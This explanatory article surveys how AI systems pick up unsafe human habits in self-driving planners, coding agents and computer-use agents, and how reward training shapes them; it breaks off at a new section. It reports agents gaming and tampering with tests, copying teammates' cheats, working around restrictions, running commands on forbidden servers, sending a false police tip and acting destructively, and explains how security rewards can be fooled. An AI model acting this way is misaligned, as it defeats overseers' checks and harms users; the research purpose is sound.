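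A frozen copy of human driving reduces this problem, but may not remove it. The Plan-R1 team added random errors to the learning car's position and measured how well the copy still predicted everyone else's movements. When the added errors were around 10 metres, the copy's average error in predicting the others' final positions rose from 3.01 to 3.59 metres. The team takes this as evidence that the simulation stays reliable when the car behaves unusually. It could also mean that the simulated road users respond little to where the car is. A better test would make the car do something lawful but uncommon, such as stopping fully at an empty junction, and check whether the cars behind it slow down as real drivers would.

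The evaluation was also limited because it took place entirely in simulation, and the test vehicles in reactive traffic followed a simple car-following formula. On interPlan, a benchmark that adds obstacles and changes the traffic to create unusual situations, Plan-R1 scored 56.64, slightly below the 57.74 scored by PLUTO, one of the planners that had copied the speeding driver. Training on rules had corrected a specific habit but had not made Plan-R1 better than PLUTO in unfamiliar situations.

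### Tesla's rolling stops

Road cases show why it matters whether a company programmed a behaviour or a network learned it. The rolling stop that Tesla recalled in 2022 was programmed. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* explains that a software update introduced it. The filing with NHTSA lists seven conditions for using it, including that the owner had enabled it in the settings. If any condition was not met, the function did not activate and the car was supposed to stop fully. Tesla introduced the function in October 2020 and decided to disable it in January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator.

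Disabling the function didn't end the regulator's concerns about incomplete stops. Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with its Full Self-Driving Beta software in February 2023. The regulator gave examples such as cars not stopping completely and driving straight on from turn-only lanes, and said the software did not always follow speed limits. The recall came before Tesla demonstrated version 12, which was trained end to end on human video, so version 12's copying of human drivers can't explain the faults. According to Kothari, version 11 still contained more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code.

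Greenspun (2023) quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk on how Tesla chose the video for its learned system. The biography reports that the project had analysed 10 million frames from customers' cars by early 2023. Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, told Isaacson that "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Workers who labelled the video, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the driving. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

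That standard probably excludes harsh braking and dangerous overtaking, but passengers may still give five stars to a driver who rolls gently through an empty junction.

Tesla has so many cars that it should be able to find enough recordings of full stops. Even if only 0.5% of people stop fully, as Tesla estimates, 10 million recorded approaches to stop signs would include 50,000 full stops, though the company would have to check that some were at empty junctions. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs, but that doesn't show whether it used selected recordings, artificial examples or a reward.

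### Investigations into traffic violations

US regulators have since investigated more serious violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes a preliminary investigation that began on 7 October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million Teslas. The agency had identified 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

Many of the reports concern red lights. In six, a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with other vehicles. Some of the cars appear to have stopped completely before driving into the junction. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. The agency understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there. Other reports describe cars entering opposing lanes, trying to turn the wrong way into a road, or going straight from a turn-only lane.

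Most of these cars were probably not copying a common human habit. Few people stop at a red light and then drive into crossing traffic, or choose an oncoming lane after a turn. Repeated failures at one junction suggest that the software misread the signals or layout there. The system might also have learned to move when neighbouring cars move, even when their light is green and its own is red. That would be an error in learning from people rather than an unsafe human habit.

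In December, the agency asked Tesla for information that could help distinguish these causes. It had by then received 62 complaints, 14 reports under its crash-reporting order and four media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires a timeline for every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, that includes what the car perceived, whether that was accurate, what movement the car planned and what it told the driver. If a car recognised a red light and still planned to go, a developer should examine the training data and reward. A larger penalty for running red lights would help little if the car saw a green light that wasn't there.

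The investigation was still open in March 2026, when Electrek reported that the agency had upgraded a separate investigation into crashes in poor visibility. These proceedings document incidents and allegations, but opening an investigation doesn't establish a defect.

In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether to grant a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, of which it estimated there were 1,000. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records the petitioner's allegation that the robotaxis speed in these zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and the document records no crashes. School-zone limits often apply only at certain times, so a rule-based reward that used a single speed limit for each road would treat some unlawful driving as lawful.

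### Whether cars should drive like people

Some developers argue that an automated car can be too law-abiding or too cautious for the traffic around it. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said that overly passive cars disrupted traffic and that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco.

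Waymo also defends assertive driving as a safety measure. SFist (2025) quotes David Margines, another Waymo product manager, as saying that an assertive driver is more predictable because it does what other people expect. This is plausible at a busy junction. If a car waits when everyone expects it to go, the drivers behind may try to pass it, and drivers on the other roads may not know whose turn it is.

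But a car that is predictable to drivers can still alarm pedestrians. The Wall Street Journal describes a man on a crosswalk who was surprised when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. A human driver might do the same, but the pedestrian could look at the driver to judge whether they had seen him. In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins argues that making the cars more human-like undermines the company's case that they are safer than people.

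Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* cites a reinsurer's finding that Waymo's cars generated 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* also reports 96% fewer injury-causing crashes at junctions. Slotkin, a doctor quoted in the article, says automated cars are safe partly because they can follow rules.

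These figures compare Waymo with human drivers, so they don't show whether the assertive style is safer than the old one. To find out, Waymo would need to compare crashes and near misses before and after the change, on the same streets and in similar traffic. Margines and Waymo say that driving more like humans has made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

Tesla makes a similar argument about speed in its application for European approval, where it asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic. The company examined 708 random samples in which its system had exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it.

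Matching traffic may reduce overtaking and sudden braking on a fast road. However, in every sample in the study, the car was already above the detected limit. The study shows that the car usually stayed with the traffic, but it can't show that keeping to the limit would have caused more crashes. It also gives little reassurance about a residential street where everyone drives too fast, because the danger there is mainly to pedestrians.

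Tesla also reports 40–69% fewer major collisions with its system engaged than when people drove Teslas with active safety features. The company acknowledges that it couldn't directly control for weather, time of day or traffic density. Drivers also choose when to engage the system and remain responsible for supervising it. Even if the system is safer overall than manual driving, removing a particular habit it learned from people could make it safer.

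The case for following the law is stronger for a fleet than for one driver. Suppose one rolling stop in 100,000 causes a crash. A person who rolls through ten stop signs a day would expect a crash about once every 27 years and might reasonably think the habit harmless. A million cars with the same habit would cause about 100 crashes a day. The company also has less excuse than a regulator for leaving the habit in place, because it can change every car with one update, while a regulator would have to retrain a million people.

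Much of what people call human-like driving is lawful, such as taking a reasonable gap in traffic or edging forward to show that the car is about to turn. A developer can train the car to copy these conventions from people while using rule-based rewards for speed limits, red lights and full stops. If the company believes that breaking a rule is sometimes safer, it should write down the conditions and test them separately, as it would for passing the broken-down lorry. Regulators could then accept or reject the exception, as they could with the seven conditions for Tesla's programmed rolling stop. They can't review an exception this way if a network learned it from human driving and nobody knows when the car will apply it.

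## Removing insecure habits from coding agents

Insecure code often works until someone attacks it. Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that returns a file from an uploads folder. Much public code joins the folder's path to the file name the visitor typed and opens the result. An attacker can type a name that leads out of the folder and read the server's private files. A safe version checks that the final path is still inside the folder, but both versions pass a test that requests an ordinary file.

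Public code also contains passwords written into the source, files that any user may change, and errors that the program catches and ignores. A language model trained to predict this code learns these as ordinary continuations. Reward training with functional tests, which check only that the program does what the user asked, may then favour the careless version. Writing a password into the code avoids having to set up secure storage for it. Opening a file to every user clears a permission error, and ignoring an error can keep the program running until the test has finished.

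### What functional tests do to insecure code

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They trained small coding models with PPO on tasks that included database queries built from user input. Such queries can allow SQL injection, in which an attacker types text that the database runs as a command. A detector checked whether user input could reach the database without passing through a safeguard. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model did on 85 test tasks.

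| Reward | Passed functional tests | Passed the detector | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reward training) | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Functional tests only | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Detector only | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Both | 86% | 100% | 86% |

Training on functional tests alone cut the number of solutions that passed the detector from 75 to 5. Models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters showed similar drops, so chance probably doesn't explain the result. By the odds rule, a shift this large means the tests probably favoured unsafe queries, perhaps because pasting text into a query is easier to get right.

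The effect was much smaller on tasks covering 17 other types of weakness, where the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate fell from 39% to 35%. A developer can't assume that functional tests will leave an insecure habit at its base rate, but the size of the change depends on the task.

### How often working code is insecure

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes to test agents on whole software projects. They searched public Python projects for changes that fixed a vulnerability. For each one, they went back to the version before the fix, had an AI agent delete the flawed feature, and had another write a request for it. The agent under test received the request and the rest of the project. Functional tests checked whether its feature worked, and tests added with the original fix checked for the old vulnerability. The researchers kept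 a task only if the human code from before the fix passed the functional tests and failed the security tests.

In one task, an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet had to write the password check for Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Its version worked but returned immediately if an account had no usable password, so an attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames exist.

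The published figures come from different versions of the benchmark. On an earlier version with 200 tasks, the best agent at producing working code, SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 61% of the tasks but only 10.5% securely, so 82.8% of its working solutions were insecure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented a revised version with 186 tasks at ICML, a machine-learning conference. On that version, the same agent solved 57% of the tasks and 11.8% securely, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure.

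Newer models do better. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, tests these models on a modified set of the SusVibes tasks and removes solutions it judges the model copied or memorised.

| Agent and model | Date in 2026 | Working | Working and secure | Share of working solutions that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
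| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The first two rows come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the others from two posts by Compagna (2026), *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*. The Astra post gives Fable 5.1 a slightly lower security score of 36.9%. Security has improved a good deal, but more than half of the working solutions from the best September models still failed a security test.

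Telling Claude 4 Sonnet to be careful did little good. The standard SusVibes prompt already included a general security reminder. When Zhao and colleagues also named the type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that worked fell from 61% to 56%, and the share that were both working and secure stayed at 10.5%. The agent fixed some vulnerabilities but broke features it had previously got right.

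### Why these failures don't prove inheritance

Every SusVibes task is one where a human programmer wrote the vulnerability, so the human failure rate is 100% by design. An agent's 79% failure rate therefore doesn't show that agents are safer than people, or that they learned the flaws from people. On some tasks, any programmer who didn't know the history would make the same mistake. The request never mentions the hazard, so an agent with no human habits could easily miss it too.

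In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues rebuilt 105 C and C++ tasks from the points where people had introduced vulnerabilities, so that agents and people could be compared more fairly. This puts the agent in a situation more like the programmer's, but the test still includes only tasks where people had introduced vulnerabilities.

The models also differ in the flaws they avoid. For tasks that three models had all solved, Zhao and colleagues listed the types of weakness that each model avoided more than a quarter of the time. Of these types, 58% didn't overlap. One might expect more agreement if the models had simply copied the same habits from similar public code, but the benchmark has fewer than three tasks per type of weakness, so much of the difference could be chance.

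Models memorise some public code. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two* describes solutions that reproduced long comments from the original project and official vulnerability numbers that appeared nowhere in the task. In these cases the model had memorised the fix, which raises its security score. A developer would still have to vary how common a flaw is in the training data to show that the model had inherited it.

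### Insecure actions and pull requests

Coding agents also install software, set permissions and configure databases. *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025) recorded more than 12,000 actions by an open-source agent on 93 set-up tasks, using five models from 2024 and 2025. A language-model classifier found at least one insecure action in 21% of the runs. The most common type exposed a secret, such as a database password written into a script. Others gave every user full control of a file, ran a downloaded script without checking it, or switched off a protection such as database authentication.

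The classifier flagged 1.8% of individual actions. In a sample of 500 human-labelled actions, it caught 11 of the 18 insecure ones and raised no false alarms, so the true rate may be nearer 3%. Most of the actions it missed were ambiguous, such as ones that might be acceptable on a test machine.

Runs without an insecure action succeeded more often. With GPT-4.1, 55% of them succeeded, compared with 31% of the others. This may not mean that a reward for success would discourage insecure actions, because hard tasks may lead to both more failures and more risky workarounds. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so the developer needs to know whether, on a given task, attempts that open up a file's permissions succeed more often than attempts that don't.

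When Kozak and colleagues told the agent what was wrong with an insecure action, it corrected the problem 70% of the time on average. The agent was therefore often able to act more safely but didn't do so by default, which is encouraging for reward training.

Similar problems appear in real projects. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) examined 4,022 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by agents and found at least one security "smell", a pattern that suggests a weakness, in 38.9% of them. Most of the smells concerned the integrity of third-party software used by the project. A smell may not be an exploitable vulnerability, and without matching human pull requests the figure doesn't show whether agents are more careless than people.

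The most serious smells were almost all passwords or keys written into the code. Human collaborators introduced 67.6% of the real secrets that leaked, and reviews missed 81.1% of the leaked credentials before the code was merged. A developer who collects such projects to train the next model can't assume that the agent wrote all the careless code, or that code that passed review is clean.

### Adding security to the reward

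Yao and colleagues' reward averages two scores, one for the share of functional tests passed and one for passing the detector. Code that doesn't run gets −1. The test score is needed because, in early experiments with the detector alone, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which contain no vulnerabilities.

Yao and colleagues also compared reward training with imitation of safe solutions. On the tasks covering 17 types of weakness, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on safe examples produced code that was both working and secure 46% of the time, against 62% for the model trained with the combined reward. The imitation-trained model's code worked more often, but much of it was still insecure. With the smallest model, imitation did slightly better overall. They measured security with the same detector they had used as the reward, so some of the reward-trained model's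 advantage may come from learning what that detector flags.

Earlier methods often made code more secure but less likely to work. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's average functionality score fell from 57% to 37% with one method and to 40% with the other. Wu and colleagues instead trained a language model to detect vulnerabilities and used its output as a reward, with extra terms to discourage the agent from deleting code.

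Their formula gives 2 points to a correctly formatted solution that is insecure but about as long as the original model's. A secure one of similar length, with 80% of the same structure, gets 7.6. An empty program also counts as secure, but the length terms lower its total to −3. Solutions can grow by up to half without penalty, because most security fixes add code.

With this reward, functionality stayed at 56%, and a combined score for safe and working code rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. The gain is modest, but both earlier methods had lowered the score to about 20%. However, the length and structure terms reward resemblance to the original model's code rather than testing whether the program works, which could discourage a secure solution that needs a different design.

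Security tests are a more direct measure, but few projects have good ones. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write tests that try to attack a feature. They accepted a set of tests only if it ran without errors and at least one test failed on the old vulnerable code and passed on the fixed code. The tests check the effect of the attack, such as whether a malicious script would run, rather than whether the code uses the same fix as the human programmers.

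Training a 4-billion-parameter model with these tests raised its share of working solutions by 19.7 percentage points and its share of working and secure ones by 6.2. Human-written tests gave gains of 14.9 and 4.4 points. One likely reason for the smaller gains is that human-written tests often reject safe solutions that differ from the original fix. The new tests cut such errors by 83%. Even with the new tests, the share of working solutions rose about three times as much as the share that were also secure.

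### When the security check is wrong

An agent trained against a faulty security check can learn to write the vulnerabilities that the check misses. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example in which the analyser CodeQL passed code that would let an attacker run commands. CodeQL lost track of the attacker's input because of the way the code caught errors. Another analyser, Bandit, flagged the code. An agent rewarded for passing CodeQL could learn to add such error handling and score well with unsafe code.

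Similarly, checks that look for the presence of a safeguard can pass code that never uses it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test by DryRun Security, which sells code-scanning software. Three agents built two applications, and 26 of their 30 pull requests contained a vulnerability. Every application included code to limit repeated requests, but no agent had connected it.

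FALCON, the system that Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, tries to attack the program that a coding agent has written. A language model writes scripts that feed the program hostile input. The system runs them in a sandbox and uses fixed rules to check for signs that an attack succeeded. A separate step rejects scripts that fake a successful attack without using the agent's code.

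When Le and colleagues ran known test inputs, FALCON's fixed rules caught 97% of vulnerabilities and wrongly flagged 2% of safe cases, while CodeQL caught 34% and wrongly flagged 18%. These rates let us estimate how each would treat code that lacks an input check.

Suppose an agent leaves out the path check in 70% of its file-download functions. Without the check, a function passes 94% of the functional tests. With it, a function passes 90%, because the check rejects a few legitimate file names. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the gap is +0.04. Now suppose that, as in Le and colleagues' training, half the reward comes from the functional tests and half from a security score of 1 if the check finds nothing and 0 otherwise. FALCON's rules give unsafe functions an average security score of 0.03 and safe ones 0.98, so the gap becomes

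0.5 × (0.94 − 0.90) + 0.5 × (0.03 − 0.98) ≈ −0.46.

With β = 0.05, the odds rule predicts how often the trained agent would leave out the path check.

| Reward | Average reward gap | If errors are random on each attempt | If the same code always gets the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests only | +0.04 | 84% | 84% |
| Functional tests and CodeQL | −0.06 | 42% | 74% |
| Functional tests and FALCON's rules | −0.46 | 0.03% | 9% |

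The last column is closer to how these tools behave. CodeQL misses about two-thirds of the unsafe functions from the start. These earn slightly more reward than the safe functions it doesn't flag, because they pass more functional tests, so training shifts the agent towards them. The share of solutions that CodeQL flags falls from 29% to almost none, while the share without a path check rises from 70% to 74%. Even if CodeQL supplied the whole reward, the share without a path check would fall only to 65%.

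Le and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. They trained two coding models with different security rewards and measured how often the models' code both worked and was secure on tests not used in training.

| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues' analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| A learned security scorer | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Analyser and learned scorer | 38.0% | 56.9% |
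| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and learned scorer | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model increased the reward it was trained on. With the smaller model, the reward from the analyser or the learned scorer kept rising, but the share of code that was both working and secure eventually fell. Combining the analyser with the learned scorer didn't help, perhaps because they missed some of the same vulnerabilities, but adding FALCON to either one did.

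An agent can game FALCON too. If none of its scripts produces usable evidence, the code gets the full security reward during training. Le and colleagues chose this rule to avoid punishing safe code, but it also rewards code that the scripts can't reach. They warn that reusing the same scripts could teach an agent to resist only those attacks, and suggest writing new scripts periodically.

Developers therefore need security tests that are not part of the reward, and they need to measure how often code is both secure and working. Tessa and colleagues cite a method whose security rate fell from 72% to 29% when the code also had to work. In a small pilot, *SecureCodeRL* (2026) reported that the security scanner Bandit found no issues in any of its model's code, but only 5% of the programs passed even one test.

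### Carelessness and tampering with tests

An agent can also get reward by cheating on the tests. *One to More, More to One* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. In verifier exploitation, the agent changes or bypasses the tests so that a wrong solution passes. In solution leakage, it finds the original fix in the project's later history or in another copy of the code.

A missing path check is different because the agent has still written the feature the user asked for. Public code contains many such omissions, and the agent may leave out the check even when it can't see any tests. Tampering earns reward only when there is a test to pass, so reward training can teach it to an agent that almost never did it before. To tell the two apart, a developer can again compare the reference policy with the final one, running each with the tests visible and then hidden. If only the final policy writes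 code to fool the tests, and only when it can see them, reward training probably taught it to.

A security test can penalise an agent for omitting a check, but the agent may tamper with the test. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues add the security tests only after the agent has finished, run them in a fresh environment, and discard any changes the agent made to the test files. They also remove the project's history. When they left the history and internet access in place on SusVibes, agents found and used the original solution in 16% of 5,174 runs, even though the prompt forbade it.

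### Copying from the code in front of the agent

Coding agents can also pick up bad habits from the code they work on. OpenAI reported in 2021 that Codex, an early coding model, wrote worse code when its prompt contained subtly buggy code, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. An agent working in a carelessly written codebase may therefore write less careful code, even though its weights haven't changed.

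In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested a related effect with newer models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test, and an honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

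Approval made a large difference to whether agents copied cheats, but rejection didn't prevent copying. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated, possibly because the rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. Honest warnings reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

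The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The effect also depended on how much of the earlier work the agent had access to. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

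Vaid's results show that testing an agent alone can miss behaviour that appears when it sees other agents' work. A developer should therefore also test the agent in projects that already contain insecure code, and should remove rejected solutions from the records that other agents read. Vaid studied a cheat that the instructions had forbidden, so the results don't show how readily agents copy an ordinary flaw such as a missing input check.

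## Removing careless habits from agents that use a computer

A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and acts by clicking and typing, so it sees the same warnings, consent boxes and advertisements as a person does. Developers usually start with a model that processes text and images. They train it to predict the next click or keystroke in recordings of people using computers, then reward it for completing tasks. A program assigns the reward, typically after checking the files, settings or web pages the agent leaves behind.

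### What the recordings contain

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentNet, an open collection of 22,625 recorded tasks. The team recruited annotators through crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies, and the annotators installed a recorder on their own computers. It captured the screen, the mouse, the keyboard and the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and other elements on the screen. The team suggested about 200 applications and websites and asked for complex tasks, which took 18.6 steps on average. Reviewers graded each task on how clear, varied and complex it was, so a recording could earn the top grade even if the annotator had clicked past a warning.

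Software then merged thousands of small movements into steps and paired each step with a screenshot. For a click, it chose a screenshot taken before the mouse began to move, because a pointer already on the button would show where to click.

Unlike earlier projects, Wang and colleagues accepted demonstrations that contained mistakes, because an agent needs to learn to notice and correct them. They had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compare the screenshots before and after each step and flag steps that were wrong or redundant. They did not train the agent on the flagged steps, but they used the model's comments on them in the written reasoning for later steps. In one comparison, this richer reasoning raised an agent's success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, from 11.5% to 15.3%.

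*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) labelled the errors in 100 AgentNet recordings. Most were misclicks, typing errors and wrong menus, as one would expect from people who knew what they were trying to do. The paper also points out that comparing screenshots from before and after a step can't reveal an error whose effects appear later.

This kind of filter probably fails to remove careless consent. Clicking "Continue" on a warning moves the task forward, so the step looks correct. Opening the warning's details, reading them and going back leaves the screen as it was, so the filter might flag these careful steps as redundant. A developer who uses such recordings should search them separately for warnings and consent boxes, and check what the filter removed around each one.

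### Following one warning through training

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague a link to a report. After the agent clicks "Share", it sees a warning that anyone with the link will be able to open the file.

| Step | Careless run | Careful run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the report | Opens the report |
| 2 | Clicks "Share" | Clicks "Share" |
| 3 | Clicks "Continue" on the warning | Clicks "Change access" |
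| 4 | Sends the link | Selects the colleague |
| 5 | | Clicks "Save" |
| 6 | | Sends the link |

If annotators clicked "Continue" in 70% of such recordings, an accurate clone gives that click a probability of 70%.

The reward then depends on whether the colleague can open the report. Both runs can pass, but the careful one has two more steps that can fail. If each step fails 2% of the time, the careless run succeeds 92.2% of the time and the careful run 88.6%, a reward gap of about +0.037. With a KL weight of 0.05, the odds rule predicts that the trained agent will click "Continue" 83% of the time, up from 70%.

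Here the developer could improve the final check by also testing whether a stranger can open the file. That works because the careless click shows in the final state, but carelessness often doesn't. If an agent opens an attachment despite a warning and the attachment happens to be harmless, the final state is the same as if the agent had checked the sender first.

A penalty for carelessness has to be based on step 3, including the screenshot from before the click, because the click is recorded only as a position on the screen and the next screenshot no longer shows the warning. If the developer subtracts 0.30 from the reward whenever the agent clicks "Continue" on this warning without changing the access, the predicted rate falls to about 1%.

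### Tests with pop-ups and consent boxes

Dark patterns are page designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend to make. For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) wrote code that added 123 dark patterns to 55 live shopping, travel and media websites, and built 313 tasks around them. They tested five agents and 29 people. The people thought they were in a simulated shopping study, and 25 of them believed that the designs came from the websites themselves.

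The table shows how often people and agents avoided the trap. Three of the agents used Browser Use, a program that gives a language model both a screenshot and the page's code. The other two, from OpenAI and Anthropic, received only screenshots.

| Design | People | Browser Use agents | Screenshot-only agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up advertisement | 86% | 93–100% | 66% |
| Advertisement disguised as a button | 60% | 45–69% | 84% |
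| Wording that shames the user | 85% | 88–94% | 83–97% |
| Confusing wording | 47% | 43–52% | 34–44% |
| Option selected in advance | 44% | 13–37% | 19–24% |
| Hidden costs or terms | 18% | 8–9% | 9–15% |
| All nine types | 68% | 64–68% | 62–64% |

People and agents had trouble with much the same designs. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between people and an agent on any single design, but many of the comparisons had only about 30 trials, so the study could easily miss a large difference. For example, one agent avoided preselected options 13% of the time, compared with 44% for people.

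These results show that the agents' behaviour resembles people's, but they don't establish why. One comparison counts against the simple explanation that agents copy human habits. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided 93% of pop-up advertisements when it used Browser Use, but 66% when it saw only screenshots. With disguised advertisements, it avoided 47% with Browser Use and 84% with screenshots alone. The underlying model was the same, so a difference in what it had learned from people can't explain the gap. Guo and colleagues found that Browser Use could mark a faint close button that was hard to see in a screenshot, but sometimes cut off the small "Advertisement" label.

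Several participants said they closed pop-ups by reflex, without reading them. This reflex is useful when the pop-up is an advertisement but risky when it contains a security warning or a pre-ticked option. Penalising an agent for closing any pop-up quickly would punish some good behaviour, so the penalty has to depend on what the pop-up says.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on mock websites with 16 manipulative designs. In one task, an agent running GPT-4o agreed to personalised advertising because it took the consent box to be a required step in subscribing to a video creator. Four agents, all general language models running in Browser Use, left a harmful default setting in place. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator, stopped to ask the user. The published results give one outcome per agent and design,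 so they are better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen.

In the same study, 22 people did half the tasks themselves and changed the harmful default only 33% of the time. Tang and colleagues attribute the human failures to habit and quick scanning, and the agents' failures to a focus on finishing. Two agents noted in their written reasoning that the box was already ticked, but left it alone. One of them, running Claude 3.7, also noticed a duplicate item in the shopping cart and paid for it anyway, although 70% of people avoided that trap.

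The shopping cart case is some evidence against copying from people, since most people corrected the order. The ticked box case is less informative, because people often leave such boxes ticked too, and an agent's written reasoning may not give the real cause of its action. Neither study varied the demonstrations or the reward, so neither can show that an agent inherited its habit from people.

There is less evidence on irreversible actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in coding sessions where evaluators supplied the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of cases and the earlier Opus 4.6 in 40–48%. Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. The monitoring figure measures different conduct from the destructive-behaviour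 rates, which come from situations that evaluators had designed to be difficult. None of these figures comes with a human rate for comparison.

### Whether persistence comes from people or from reward

An agent that clicks past a warning may have learned to do so from people who did the same, or from training in which runs that stopped at an obstacle got no reward. The second explanation matters most when the obstacle is a real restriction and the agent should give up or ask.

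Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases where the distinction is hard to draw. Claude models ran commands on a server they should not have used, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and found ways around limits on data or tools. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classed most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The company reported minimal real-world impact from the cases it had found.

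A simple calculation supports the reward explanation by showing that reward training can make a behaviour common even if hardly anyone in the recordings showed it. Suppose an agent meets a restriction it should respect. Stopping earns a reward of 0, while a workaround finishes the task 90% of the time and earns 0.9 on average. With a KL weight of 0.05, reward training multiplies the odds of the workaround by exp(18), or about 66 million. A model that tried the workaround only once in 10,000 attempts before reward training would end up using it more than 99.9% of the time, provided training lasted long enough to reinforce those rare attempts.

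Human text contains plenty of advice on how to get around technical obstacles. An agent may learn workarounds from that text, and the reward may then determine how often it uses them.

The choice of tasks can also teach persistence. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* describes another training collection, ProCUA-SFT, which contains 93,566 desktop runs by a language model. Its developers removed impossible goals before the runs began. This saves computing time, but it also removes the tasks in which an agent should stop and explain why it can't continue. A collection of human recordings has the same gap if annotators submit only the tasks they finished.

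Other evidence from Anthropic is mixed. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had seen a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. That fits the reward explanation, but a model could also have learned such persistence from people. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes a different behaviour, Claude's blackmail in tests, came originally from internet text portraying AI as evil and concerned with self-preservation. Even if Anthropic is right, stories about AI are not demonstrations of office work, so we can't infer from this where the persistence comes from.

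One of the October cases doesn't fit either explanation well. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that a model had to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and sent a made-up tip through a police form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, among other things, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though it said its view of the cases might change with further analysis.

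A developer could test how reward training affects careless habits by comparing the reference policy (the model before reward training) with the final model on the same blocked tasks, or by training two more copies, one with credit for stopping correctly and one without. Descriptions of what finished models did can't establish this effect.

### Rewarding the steps as well as the result

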